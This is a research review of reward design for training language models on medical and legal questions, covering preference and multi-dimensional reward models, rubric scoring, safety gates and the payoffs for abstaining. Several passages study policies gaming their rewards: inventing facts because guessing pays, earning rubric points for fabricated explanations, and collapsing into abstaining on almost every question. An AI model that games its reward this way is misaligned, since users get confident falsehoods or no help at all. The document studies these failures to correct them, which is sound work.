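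Franzone and colleagues did not train a policy on their reward, so whether the reward would lead to better legal answers remains unknown. Outside law, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025) did train a policy on their reward, in *RAG-Reward*. They had OpenAI's o3-mini compare answers for hallucination (content that the supplied documents do not support), comprehensiveness, verbosity and use of sources. They trained a reward model on 35,000 pairs from web questions, restaurant data and news articles. It matched o3-mini's choice in 84.3% of test pairs, compared with 75.9% for the best general reward model.

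People agreed with o3-mini's labels in 81% of 300 cases. If the reward model's errors are independent of o3-mini's, its choices would match people's only about 71% of the time. The reward model was still accurate enough to improve a policy. Zhang and colleagues sampled 16 answers per question from a Mistral model and trained it on the highest-reward answer. Human raters then preferred the new model's answers in 66% of 150 comparisons. However, the test used only one round of training, and lay raters can check summaries of restaurant data more easily than legal advice.

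### One score or several

A single score does not show why an expert preferred an answer. Suppose a doctor prefers answer A because its dose is correct, although answer B explains the treatment more kindly. This pair trains a single-score model to favor everything about A, including its cold tone. With many varied pairs, the model can learn that the dose was decisive, but expert data are rarely so plentiful. A multi-dimensional reward model, which gives separate scores for accuracy, tone and other qualities, can learn from the same pair that A is more accurate and B has the better tone.

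Shanghai Mingpin, a Chinese medical data company, developed one such method, MR-RML. *Multidimensional Rubric-oriented Reward Model Learning via Geometric Projection Reference Constraints* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which starts with a grid of quality dimensions, clinical scenarios and medical disciplines. One cell might combine the accuracy of medication advice with common childhood illnesses and pharmacy. For each cell, a language model writes questions and criteria. One question is whether a three-year-old taking acetaminophen (paracetamol) can also have a compound cold medicine. A good answer must warn that the cold medicine may contain the same drug and that the combined dose can damage the liver.

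The developers then produce answers at three levels of quality. Poor answers contain deliberate errors, such as a wrong dose or a missing warning. Medium answers come from a general medical model, and good ones from a model that has the relevant guidelines. A judge scores every answer on each dimension. For each dimension separately, the training program picks the best answer, the worst and one in between, so the same answer can be the good example for accuracy and the poor one for communication.

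The reward model turns each question and answer into a vector (a list of numbers), v, and the written description of a dimension into another vector, d. The answer's score on that dimension is the projection of v onto d:

score = (v · d) / |d|

The score measures how far v extends in the direction of d. If d is (3, 4), its length is 5, and an answer with the vector (2, 1) scores (6 + 4) / 5 = 2. An answer with the vector (4, −3), which is at a right angle to d, scores 0. One model can therefore score answers on every dimension that has a written description.

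Training uses the Bradley-Terry loss from the first section on all three pairs. Writing L(a, b) for −log sigmoid(score of a − score of b), the loss for one dimension is

L(good, poor) + L(good, medium) + L(medium, poor) + λ × [L(good, poor) − L(good, medium) − L(medium, poor)]²

The first three terms put the answers in order. Jin and colleagues add the squared term, with a weight λ, to keep the medium answer between the other two and to stop the gap between the extremes from growing too large. The term achieves the first aim, because for a given gap between good and poor it is smallest when the medium answer lies halfway. It does not achieve the second. The bracket equals about −0.50 when adjacent scores are one point apart and about −0.09 when they are three points apart, so once the order is right, the term rewards larger gaps, as the rest of the loss does.

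During training with GRPO, the program adds the dimension scores with equal weight. The policy again receives a single number, and a high communication score can offset a low safety score.

The company used this method to train Qwen3-32B, an open model, and reports scores of 62.7 out of 100 on HealthBench and 44.7 on the benchmark's 1,000 hardest questions. It describes these as improvements of 45% and 85%, which implies starting scores of about 43 and 24. The gains are self-reported and reflect the whole process, including training the policy directly on the best answers before GRPO began. Jin and colleagues state that the geometric term clearly improves on ordinary reward modelling and that the method cuts expert labour by over 90%, but they publish no comparison to support either claim. They also present the grid as a way to keep up with changing medical standards, but they did not test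 it on a revised guideline.

### Putting the criterion into the input

*ProMedical* (Geng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) produces separate scores more directly. Its reward model takes a criterion, the question and the answer as input, and scores the answer on that criterion only. If ten criteria apply to a question, one pair of answers becomes up to ten training examples, each labelled with the answer that is better on that criterion. The loss is again the Bradley-Terry loss, but both answers' scores depend on the criterion.

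MR-RML describes each dimension once, in general terms, whereas ProMedical's criteria are specific to each question. For a question about endurance sport after treatment for an irregular heartbeat, one criterion requires the answer to name high-level endurance sport as an established risk factor.

Researchers at the Chinese company Xunfei Healthcare collected about 50,000 questions. Gemini 3 Pro wrote criteria for judging the answers, and medical professionals corrected them in batches of 500. The corrected criteria then served as examples for the next round. Experts accepted 96.4% of the final criteria. GPT-4.1 judged the answers against these criteria and agreed with experts in 93.2% of cases. About a third of its errors were missed violations, and half of those came from misunderstood medical definitions.

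Geng and colleagues sort the criteria into proficiency (accuracy and completeness), excellence (extras such as empathy) and safety. To compare two answers, they first count safety violations, and the answer with fewer wins. Proficiency decides if the counts are equal, and excellence comes last. Like the legal rule, this order prevents a strong answer from compensating for a dangerous one. For GRPO, they convert it into a number:

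reward = (proficiency + α × number of extras, limited to the range from 0 to 1 + β) − λ × number of safety violations

Proficiency runs from 0 to 1, α is the value of one extra, β is the most that extras can add to a perfect answer, and λ, the penalty for a violation, is at least 1 + β. With α = 0.1, β = 0.2 and λ = 1.2, an answer that meets every proficiency criterion, has two extras and commits one violation scores 1.2 − 1.2 = 0. An answer with half the proficiency points, no extras and no violations scores 0.5. If the penalty were only 0.3, the dangerous answer would score 0.9 and win. Safety is therefore a gate, a condition that an answer must meet before the rest of its score counts.

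The penalty helps only if the model detects the violation. On a test of 795 cases labelled by physicians, ProMedical's 8-billion-parameter reward model found 86.8% of safety violations. It picked the better answer overall in 86.6% of cases, against 76.4% for GPT-5. Nearly all of this lead came from safety, since GPT-5 was slightly better on proficiency (92.1% against 90.3%). The researchers made the test with the same procedure as the training data, which favours their model, and only 230 of its 5,505 criterion-level comparisons concern safety.

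An experiment on UltraMedical, an older set of medical preferences, gives a fairer measure of what separate criteria add. Geng and colleagues trained the same model in three ways on pairs labelled with their criteria. Ordinary preference training reached 81.9%, including the whole list of criteria in the input reached 82.3%, and using a separate example for each criterion reached 83.6%. The 1.7-point gain over ordinary training may come partly from the larger number of training examples.

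The better argument for using several scores is that they let a developer see which quality is failing and reject any response that fails on safety, which a single score can't do. GRPO training with ProMedical's reward improved Qwen3-8B's overall accuracy by 22.3% and its safety compliance by 21.7% on the researchers' own test. Extra scores are useful only if experts can tell the qualities apart, and the psychiatrists in the previous section barely distinguished the severity of harm from its likelihood.

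### Saving labels with expert-chosen features

Experts can also reduce the number of comparisons needed by choosing in advance which features the reward model uses. A model that takes raw text as input has to learn from the comparisons which of many properties matter. If experts name a few measurable features, the model only has to learn how much weight to give each one.

Suppose lawyers choose three features for judging advice to clients: the share of claims that the documents support, whether the answer states the deadline, and whether it uses plain language. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to their comparisons might give weights of 3, 1 and 0.5. An answer with full support and plain language but no deadline scores 3.5. An answer with support for 60% of its claims, a stated deadline and plain language scores 3.3. The model predicts that lawyers will prefer the first answer 55% of the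 time. A few hundred comparisons can be enough to estimate three weights. A lawyer who finds the deadline undervalued can see that its weight of 1 is the cause.

An early example is a 2024 project on summarising product reviews for online shopping. The researchers built knowledge of the field into the reward model, so they needed only 940 human comparisons, 21 times fewer than they would otherwise have used. People preferred the resulting summaries to those of the best earlier system 68% of the time.

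A product summary has few features that matter, and most readers can judge them. In medicine and law, features are harder to measure. A program can check whether a deadline appears, but deciding whether a document supports a claim takes a judge or an expert, and any mistakes they make affect the score. The reward can also only reflect the features on the list. If the lawyers forget to include conflicts of interest, more comparisons won't make up for the omission until someone adds that feature.

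## Using written criteria as the reward

In the legal example above, lawyers chose the features, and their comparisons determined the weights. With a rubric, experts write the criteria and set the weights themselves, usually separately for each question, so this method needs no preference pairs.

### From verdicts to a reward

The judge decides for each criterion whether the answer meets it, yes or no, and a program computes

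reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

If the weights are 5, 3 and 1, an answer that meets the first and third criteria scores 6/9, or 0.67. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1 however long the rubric is.

A rubric can also list pitfalls, or errors to avoid. It can phrase a pitfall positively ("avoids recommending ibuprofen") and count it like any other criterion, or it can describe the error itself and give it a negative weight. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source toolkit for rubric judges, uses negative weights. It divides the total score by the sum of the positive weights and limits the result to between 0 and 1. Without the lower limit, both forms would rank answers in the same order, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation would remove the difference in scale. But the limit gives 0 to every answer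 whose penalties exceed its points, so the reward doesn't separate bad answers from worse ones during training.

Explicit aggregation adds up separate verdicts on each criterion. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric, including how important each criterion is, and gives the answer a single mark, for example from 1 to 10. This takes one call to the judge instead of one per criterion, and nobody has to choose numerical weights. But a developer can't trace a low mark to the criterion that caused it.

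### Rubrics as Rewards

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) at the data company Scale AI tested both kinds of aggregation in *Rubrics as Rewards*. They collected about 20,000 questions in medicine and about 20,000 in science, each with a reference answer. A language model wrote a rubric for each question based on the question and its reference answer. The instructions called for 7 to 20 items per rubric, and the average was 7.5. Explicit aggregation weights each item by its class: essential (1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or pitfall (0.9).

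One question lists the blood values of a 65 kg patient with severe acidosis and asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours. The essential criteria are applying the standard formula, which gives 780 milliequivalents, and recommending only about 150 milliequivalents at first. An important criterion is explaining that correcting the acidosis too quickly is risky.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GRPO on 16 answers per question. Implicit aggregation worked best. Compared with training on a judge's mark without a rubric, it raised the HealthBench score by up to 31% and accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, by up to 7%, both in relative terms. It did slightly better than training with a judge that had the reference answer but no rubric. Using the same general criteria for every question worked less well than writing a rubric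 for each one. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and the HealthBench evaluation, so some of the medical gain may reflect what that model tends to score highly.

The class labels and pitfalls contributed little. In a separate experiment on HealthBench, the trained model scored 37.2% with the full rubrics, 37.2% without the pitfalls and 38.8% without the class labels. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a language model struggles to write useful pitfalls because it must anticipate the errors the policy will make. An expert who has seen trainees make the same errors may write better ones.

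### What is lost without an expert

Physicians wrote HealthBench's rubrics, so Gunjal and colleagues could compare them with generated ones. They trained the same model on about 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested it on 1,000 others.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's mark, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's mark, with reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric from a language model without reference answers | 32.0% |
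| Rubric from physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric from a language model with reference answers | 35.9% |

Rubrics generated by a language model did as well as the physicians' rubrics when the model had a reference answer, and about four points worse when it did not. Experts may therefore contribute most by providing good answers, which a model can turn into criteria.

Two later studies are less encouraging. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 pairs of answers in which the worse answer is often longer, better formatted or more confident. Judges that wrote their own rubrics picked the better answer in about 58% of pairs, and human-written rubrics raised accuracy by about 27 percentage points. The pairs cover chat, coding, science and safety, but not professional advice.

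*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) compared how generated rubrics and experts' rubrics ranked eight recent models' answers to each question. The paper's own method did best of the six tested, with an average correlation between the two rankings of 0.43 across four benchmarks (1 means the same order, 0 no relation). The correlation was 0.39 on HealthBench and 0.52 on the law and finance tasks of PRBench, although the generator received an example answer or an expert's reasoning for these. The study has no human baseline, so it is unclear how closely two experts' rubrics would agree.

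These results may be compatible with those of Gunjal and colleagues, because a 7-billion-parameter model makes crude mistakes that a rough rubric can catch, whereas strong models' answers differ in subtler ways. If so, expert criteria become more valuable as the policy improves.

Generated rubrics can also reward fabrication. One published example from the science set of Gunjal and colleagues is a question about how "immulcifiers" affect solubility. The word appears to be a garbled form of "emulsifiers", a mistake a chemist would probably have noticed. The one-sentence reference answer doesn't mention immulcifiers, but the generated rubric gives 4 points for explaining how they work, so a policy would earn more by inventing an explanation than by questioning the term.

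Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review generated rubrics. One step of their method would also help an expert who writes criteria by hand. In this step, a language model writes deliberately bad answers that the current rubric may fail to penalise. A second model, which does not see the rubric, lists the defects in those answers, and these defects become new criteria. This raised the average correlation with expert rankings from 0.36 to 0.39, the largest gain from any step.

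### When small points outweigh a dangerous error

Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks what to take for a sore knee. Taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding. Answer A covers everything the experts wanted but adds that ibuprofen is fine if paracetamol doesn't help. Answer B only recommends paracetamol.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
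| Recommends paracetamol first | 5 | yes | yes |
| Says to inform the clinic that monitors the warfarin | 3 | yes | no |
| Suggests resting the knee | 1 | yes | no |
| Avoids recommending ibuprofen | 5 | no | yes |
| Reward | | 9/14 = 0.64 | 10/14 = 0.71 |

B correctly scores higher. Now suppose someone adds two optional items with a weight of 1 each, for mentioning a knee support and gentle exercise, and only A meets them. A then scores 11/16 (0.69) and B scores 10/16 (0.63), so training favours the dangerous answer even though the weight of the ibuprofen criterion hasn't changed.

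To prevent this under a weighted sum, the pitfall must weigh more than all the other criteria together, which now add up to 11. With a weight of 12, A scores 11/23 (0.48) and B scores 17/23 (0.74). Geng and colleagues chose their safety penalty by the same logic. The developer has to recheck the weight whenever someone adds a criterion.

*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each class of criteria a fixed number of points, which its items share. If the three minor items share 1 point, A's score returns to 9/14 and B stays ahead. However, pitfalls also share a fixed number of points, so adding a second pitfall halves the penalty for the first.

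Compensation of this kind also affects real training runs. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study with authors at ByteDance, trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions using the same criteria but combining them in different ways. A language model judged the answers on coverage (the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each question) and appropriateness (the score on separate criteria that reflect a consensus among physicians, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly).

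| How the criteria were combined | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Groups in which every criterion must hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One mark for the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |

With the weighted sum, coverage rose while appropriateness fell by more than half. The other two methods recovered about a third of the loss or slightly more without changing the wording of any criterion. Changing the weights did not help (25.3). The study's own method rewrites each group as one description and adds a condition that voids it, such as delaying urgent care. It scored 36.8 and 35.0, about the same as giving the whole rubric one mark.

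None of these rewards restored appropriateness to its level before training. Training on example answers from the same collection of rubrics did restore it, to a score of 66.3, with similar coverage, but lowered results on two multiple-choice tests. Developers who have good example answers should therefore try imitation before training on a rubric.

A sum also doesn't account for how criteria depend on each other. An answer that recommends the wrong drug can still earn a point for adjusting its dose to the patient's kidney function. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) records these dependencies in a graph and uses it to adjust the scores.

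### Gates and judge errors

A gate prevents an answer from making up for a specified error by meeting other criteria. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the rubric score by 0 if the answer violates any hard constraint and by 1 otherwise. With a gate on ibuprofen, answer A scores 0 however many optional items it meets, and answer B keeps its 0.63. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter gate for questions about images, setting the reward to 0 if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two.

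With a gate, however, a single wrong verdict can erase the whole reward. If the judge mistakenly decides that B recommends ibuprofen, B's score falls from 0.63 to 0.31 under the original weighted sum, but to 0 with the gate. If the judge overlooks the ibuprofen in A, A scores 1.0 with or without the gate.

False alarms add up when there are several gates. If the judge wrongly fails 5% of good answers on each gate and the mistakes are independent, ten gates reject 40% of good answers. Yu and colleagues' trained judge was right on 95.0% of individual criteria, but each answer had about three criteria, and the judge got all of them right for only 87.3% of answers. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) points out that independent errors partly cancel out in a weighted sum instead.

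Requiring two judges to agree before the gate rejects an answer would reduce false alarms from 5% to 0.25%, again assuming independent errors. But if each judge misses 10% of real violations, the pair would miss 19%.

Gates can also leave GRPO with nothing to learn from. If all the answers to a question fail the gate, they all score 0 and their advantages are all zero. When the ByteDance study merged its criteria into a single test that required an answer to meet all of them, the answers within about two thirds of the sampled groups received identical rewards. A large penalty avoids this problem because it still separates an unsafe answer with one violation from one with three. Gates are best kept for a few severe errors that the judge detects reliably in answers labelled by experts.

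### Weights from item response theory

Exam designers have long known that questions differ in how much they reveal about a student. Item response theory describes each question by its difficulty and its discrimination, which is how sharply it separates strong from weak students. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, applied this idea to rubrics in September 2026. They treat each answer as a student with an unknown quality z and model the chance that it meets a criterion as

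P(met) = Φ(discrimination × (z − difficulty))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. If the difficulty is 1 and the discrimination is 1, an answer of quality 0 meets the criterion 16% of the time and one of quality 2 does so 84% of the time. With a discrimination of 2, these figures become 2% and 98%.

A small network predicts both values from the text of the question and the criterion, and it keeps learning from the judge's verdicts during training. The reward is the value of z that best fits all the verdicts on an answer, given a prior that most answers are close to average. Two answers with equal points can therefore receive different rewards.

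On four sets of questions, including a medical one, Qwen3.5-4B met an average of 1.7 percentage points more criteria with this method than with ordinary weights. Llama-3.1-8B gained 0.1 points, and Qwen3.5-2B did 0.2 points worse. Each condition had only one training run, so the evidence that the method improves answers is weak. It is more promising as a way to save money, because checking only the most informative criteria came within 0.1 points of ordinary training with about half the calls to the judge.

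Discrimination is also a poor measure of a criterion's importance. If good and bad answers recommend ibuprofen equally often, avoiding it reveals little about general quality, so the model gives that criterion little influence. Answer A could then beat B again. Yazdani and colleagues state that their method assumes all criteria reflect one shared quality, but safety often doesn't. A developer could use item response theory for the ordinary criteria and keep a gate for dangerous errors.

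### Writing criteria that a judge can check

| Vague criterion | Checkable criterion | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Explains the deadline and the evidence needed | States that the client has two years to file | One requirement, with a second criterion for the evidence |
| Gives a safe dose of paracetamol | Gives a maximum of 4 g in 24 hours for a healthy adult | An explicit threshold |
| Is safe for the patient | Recommends ibuprofen to a patient on warfarin (negative weight) | A specific error |
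| Follows current guidance | Gives the treatment threshold in the named guideline, which the criterion quotes | A named source |

A criterion with two requirements leaves the judge to decide how to score an answer that meets only one, and a criterion without an explicit threshold leaves it to decide where the cutoff is. *RubricArmor (2026)* shows how an underspecified criterion lets a wrong answer pass. If a criterion checks a number or a date, the judge can extract the value from the answer and a program can compare it with the correct one. Yu and colleagues hide the correct value from the judge because it might otherwise copy that value instead of reading the answer.

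Each criterion should contain everything the judge needs. Tkachenko and colleagues' judge receives only the answer and one criterion, without the question, so it could not apply a criterion such as "gives the right dose for this child". Quoting the source in the criterion also lets a reviewer verify the criterion and find it again when the guideline changes.

Negative criteria need consistent wording. Two published examples from Gunjal and colleagues have a weight of −1, but one describes a fault ("does not mention the risks") and the other describes avoiding one ("must not incorrectly assume"), so a "yes" means opposite things. If the program is designed for positive wording and adds points for every "yes", a response gains points under the first example for omitting the risks.

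Experts should write the criteria before they see any answers, as Zhang and colleagues required for RubricBench, so that the answers don't shape the standard. Two people drafted each rubric, and a senior reviewer kept only the items they agreed on. After a trial run, developers can look for criteria that all the answers meet or all fail. When the reward is a weighted sum, these criteria have no effect on GRPO's advantages. In Yazdani and colleagues' experiments, between 52% and 81% of criteria received the same verdict for all the answers in a group. A criterion that penalizes an error should stay even if no answer makes that error yet, because the policy may start making it later.

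Some criteria are hard to judge even when they are well written. Rao and Callison-Burch had two language models check reports on AI research against experts' criteria. The models disagreed on about 14% to 15% of the criteria that asked for lists or depth, and on 28% of those that asked for critical analysis. Rao and Callison-Burch's toolkit lets a judge reply "cannot assess", and the developer decides whether to skip the criterion or count it as failed.

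### Rubric or preference model

When experts can define a good answer, a rubric separates content from presentation more reliably than a preference model does. On the RubricBench pairs, where the worse answer is often more polished, three preference models chose correctly in 47% to 50% of cases, no better than guessing. Zhang and colleagues selected these pairs to be misleading, so the gap between rubrics and preference models would be smaller on ordinary pairs.

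Rubrics also make errors easier to trace. If the policy starts omitting filing deadlines, the verdicts on the deadline criterion will show it. Verdicts can also be used to locate an error within an answer. Xie and colleagues had a judge link each criterion to a step in a mathematical solution and rewarded the steps separately, which improved Qwen3-8B's average accuracy by 3.6 points over a single rubric score. Nobody has shown yet that this works for a legal memo, which has no final answer to check.

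Preference models are better for qualities that experts can't easily define or don't think to list, such as tact in delivering bad news or good judgement about what to leave out. They also take less compute to run. With 16 answers per question and 7.5 criteria each, explicit aggregation needs 120 verdicts per question, compared with 16 scores from a preference model. Explicit aggregation also needs a new rubric for each training question, because general criteria performed poorly, while a preference model can score questions that no expert has seen.

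Gunjal and colleagues compared their rubrics with judges that gave a single mark, but not with a reward model trained on experts' comparisons, so their results don't show whether rubrics or comparisons would produce better medical answers for the same amount of expert time. A developer who can use only one method should ask a few experts to write criteria for 20 typical questions. If the experts struggle, or their criteria fail to separate answers that they clearly rank differently, comparisons are the better choice.

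## Setting the payoffs for right answers, wrong answers and "I don't know"

Under an ordinary rubric, the reply "I don't know" meets almost none of the criteria and scores close to 0. An invented answer rarely scores lower and sometimes scores much higher, so training favours inventing answers. To change this, developers have to decide how many points to give a right answer, a wrong answer and "I don't know".

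### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain in two steps why language models invent facts. The first step is about pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. A model can learn facts that recur or follow a pattern, but not a birthday that appears in a single obituary. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they predict that the pretrained model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

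Later training could teach the model to abstain on such questions, but the tests that developers use to compare models discourage this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points more on average than abstaining. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gives only partial credit. Search tools don't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still scores higher on average whenever the search finds nothing.

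In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) show how scoring by accuracy alone can count against a useful safeguard. They had four leading models of late 2025 answer 4,326 short factual questions. With the safeguard, a model answers each question twice and abstains if its answers disagree. This cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from about 28% to 9%, but its right answers also fell, from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject the safeguard. If a right answer earns a point and a wrong answer loses one, the safeguard raises the average score from 0.43 to 0.52. The other three models showed the same pattern.

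Researchers disagree about how much better scoring could achieve. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that fundamental limits and flawed data make some hallucination unavoidable, and that scoring makes it worse. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, which summarizes a 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues, says hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain. As proof, the paper describes a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise abstains. That system avoids errors by answering very little, so it doesn't show that a broadly useful model could do the same. Both sides agree that giving no credit for abstaining encourages guessing, which is reason enough to change the payoffs.

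### The threshold

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −c. If the policy has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × c

This is above 0, the value of abstaining, when

p > c / (1 + c)

With a penalty of 1, answering pays when the chance of being right exceeds 50%. A penalty of 3 raises this threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for 75%, but its own formula gives 3, as does the 2026 version.)

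Developers can also reward abstention instead of penalising errors. Payoffs of 1, 0.75 and 0 for right answers, abstentions and wrong answers create the same 75% threshold as payoffs of 1, 0 and −3. Standard GRPO treats the two versions identically, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference. For any three payoffs, the threshold is

(abstention − wrong) / (right − wrong)

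### Setting the penalty from the harm of an error

The penalty c is the ratio of the harm of a wrong answer to the benefit of a right one, both measured against giving no answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that this ratio depends on the context. Inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity of a lift, and overstating that capacity is worse than making a small mistake while helping a student to study. In the 2025 paper they call it impractical to base penalties on real harm, because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users.

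A project in one expert field has a narrower task. Its panel could sort the training questions into a few classes and decide for each how sure a junior colleague should be before answering instead of looking it up. If the experts choose 75% for general questions about a condition and 95% for children's doses, the penalties are 3 and 19. Experts would probably find it easier to give a percentage than to give c directly, but small differences near 100% change the penalty a great deal. Moving from 90% to 99% raises it from 9 to 99. Taking the median percentage and converting it is therefore safer than averaging the penalties. The classes should also be broad, because the three psychiatrists agreed poorly on the severity of harm.

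Abstaining can also do harm, for example by delaying an ambulance when someone describes the symptoms of a stroke. With c = 3, changing the payoff for abstaining from 0 to −0.5 lowers the confidence threshold for answering from 75% to 62.5%.

Another option, which Kalai and colleagues call an open rubric, is to state the penalty in the prompt, as some exams do. The same model could then be cautious in a dosing tool and guess freely in a student quiz. But stating the penalty is not enough if the model misjudges how likely its answers are to be right. When the questions included payoffs equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better to abstain every time.

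### When the judge misses errors

The threshold is correct only if the judge recognises every wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues note that several popular tests use language models as graders, which may sometimes accept a wrong answer. If the judge marks a share m of wrong answers as right, a wrong answer scores m − (1 − m) × c on average. With m = 20% and c = 1, that is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 instead of −1, and the threshold falls from 50% to 37.5%. A developer who knows m can restore the intended threshold by raising the penalty from c to (c + m) / (1 − m).

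| Penalty c | Threshold, perfect judge | Threshold, judge passes 20% of wrong answers | Penalty that restores the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 37.5% | 1.5 |
| 3 | 75% | 68.8% | 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 87.5% | 11.5 |

This correction assumes that the judge misses errors at random. If the judge always passes one kind of error, such as a plausible but fake citation, the model is rewarded for inventing citations however large the penalty is.

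A high penalty also makes the opposite mistake, rejecting a right answer, more harmful. If the judge rejects 10% of right answers and c = 9, even an answer that is certainly right gets an average reward of 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, so the policy gains nothing by answering. For the average to be positive, the judge must reject less than 1 / (1 + c) of right answers. Before choosing a penalty of 9, developers should have experts check how often the judge rejects right answers.

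### A three-valued reward inside GRPO

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy with the simplest version of these payoffs, which is +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Suppose GRPO samples four answers to a question, and two are wrong and two abstain. A binary reward that counts abstentions as wrong gives all four −1. The mean is also −1, so every advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing from them. With three values, the rewards are −1, −1, 0 and 0, and the mean is −0.5. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the wrong answers have an advantage of −1 and the abstentions +1, so the update favours abstaining.

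When a group also contains right answers, the size of the penalty determines whether abstaining becomes more or less likely. In a group with two right answers, one wrong answer and one abstention, the mean reward is 0.25 when c = 1, so the abstention scores below the mean and becomes less likely. When c = 3, the mean is −0.25, so the abstention scores above it and becomes more likely. The results differ because 67% of the attempts are right, which is between the two thresholds of 50% and 75%.

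In a group with only wrong answers and abstentions, however, the size of the penalty c has no effect, because dividing by the standard deviation produces the same advantages whether c is 1 or 9. Raising c to protect patients therefore changes the update only for groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, so its advantages still depend on c.

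Wei and colleagues tested the reward on four sets of factual questions, with and without retrieved documents. These are the averages for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Documents | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| No | Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| No | Three-valued reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Yes | None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
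| Yes | Right-or-wrong reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Yes | Three-valued reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

The right-or-wrong reward almost eliminated abstention, which supports Kalai and colleagues' argument with evidence from training. Qwen2.5-7B showed a similar pattern. Training Llama to imitate "I don't know" answers on questions it had failed in all 256 attempts worked less well, leaving 48.8% wrong answers when it was given documents.

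With documents, the three-valued reward lowered Llama's accuracy by 7.8 percentage points compared with the right-or-wrong reward, and lowered its rate of wrong answers by 28.9 percentage points. That is a good trade if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.27 points. But Llama was still right on only 70% of the questions it answered. With a penalty of 3, it would score −12 points per 100 questions, while a model that always abstains would score 0. Payoffs that suit general trivia can therefore produce a policy that answers far too often in a medical setting.

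### When the policy stops answering

A reward for abstaining can also make the policy abstain on almost every question. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions that require several searches of Wikipedia. A right answer earned 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention a fixed amount. When that amount is 0.05, answering has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of success exceeds 5%. Yet without earlier training in search, the model learned to abstain on 99.9% of questions. With no reward for abstaining, it answered 49.3% correctly. An untrained model rarely completes a search of several steps, whereas abstaining is easy and is rewarded immediately, so the model probably settled on abstention before it had learned to search.

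*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar collapse with TruthRL's payoffs, which it calls the abstention trap. Early in training, most of the groups that affect abstention contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so GRPO favours abstaining whatever the exact payoffs. Once every answer is an abstention, all the advantages are 0 and learning stops. Wei and colleagues' own runs did not collapse this way, so the trap also depends on the details of training.

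The payoffs can even make abstaining on every question the best strategy. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied the reward for abstaining on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with right answers earning 1 and wrong ones −1. Before training, and without the option to abstain, Granite (2 billion parameters) got 46.8% right and Qwen (4 billion) got 67.5%.

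| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so with a threshold of 25% neither model could gain by abstaining. Granite's usual success rate was below both of the higher thresholds, so abstaining every time was its best strategy if it could not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Developers can anticipate constant abstention by measuring the policy's success rate on each class of question before they choose c.

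The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little. Training did not always help. Before training, Qwen got 65.4% right and 27.3% wrong when allowed to abstain. Training with a reward of 0 left the error rate unchanged and lowered accuracy by almost ten points.

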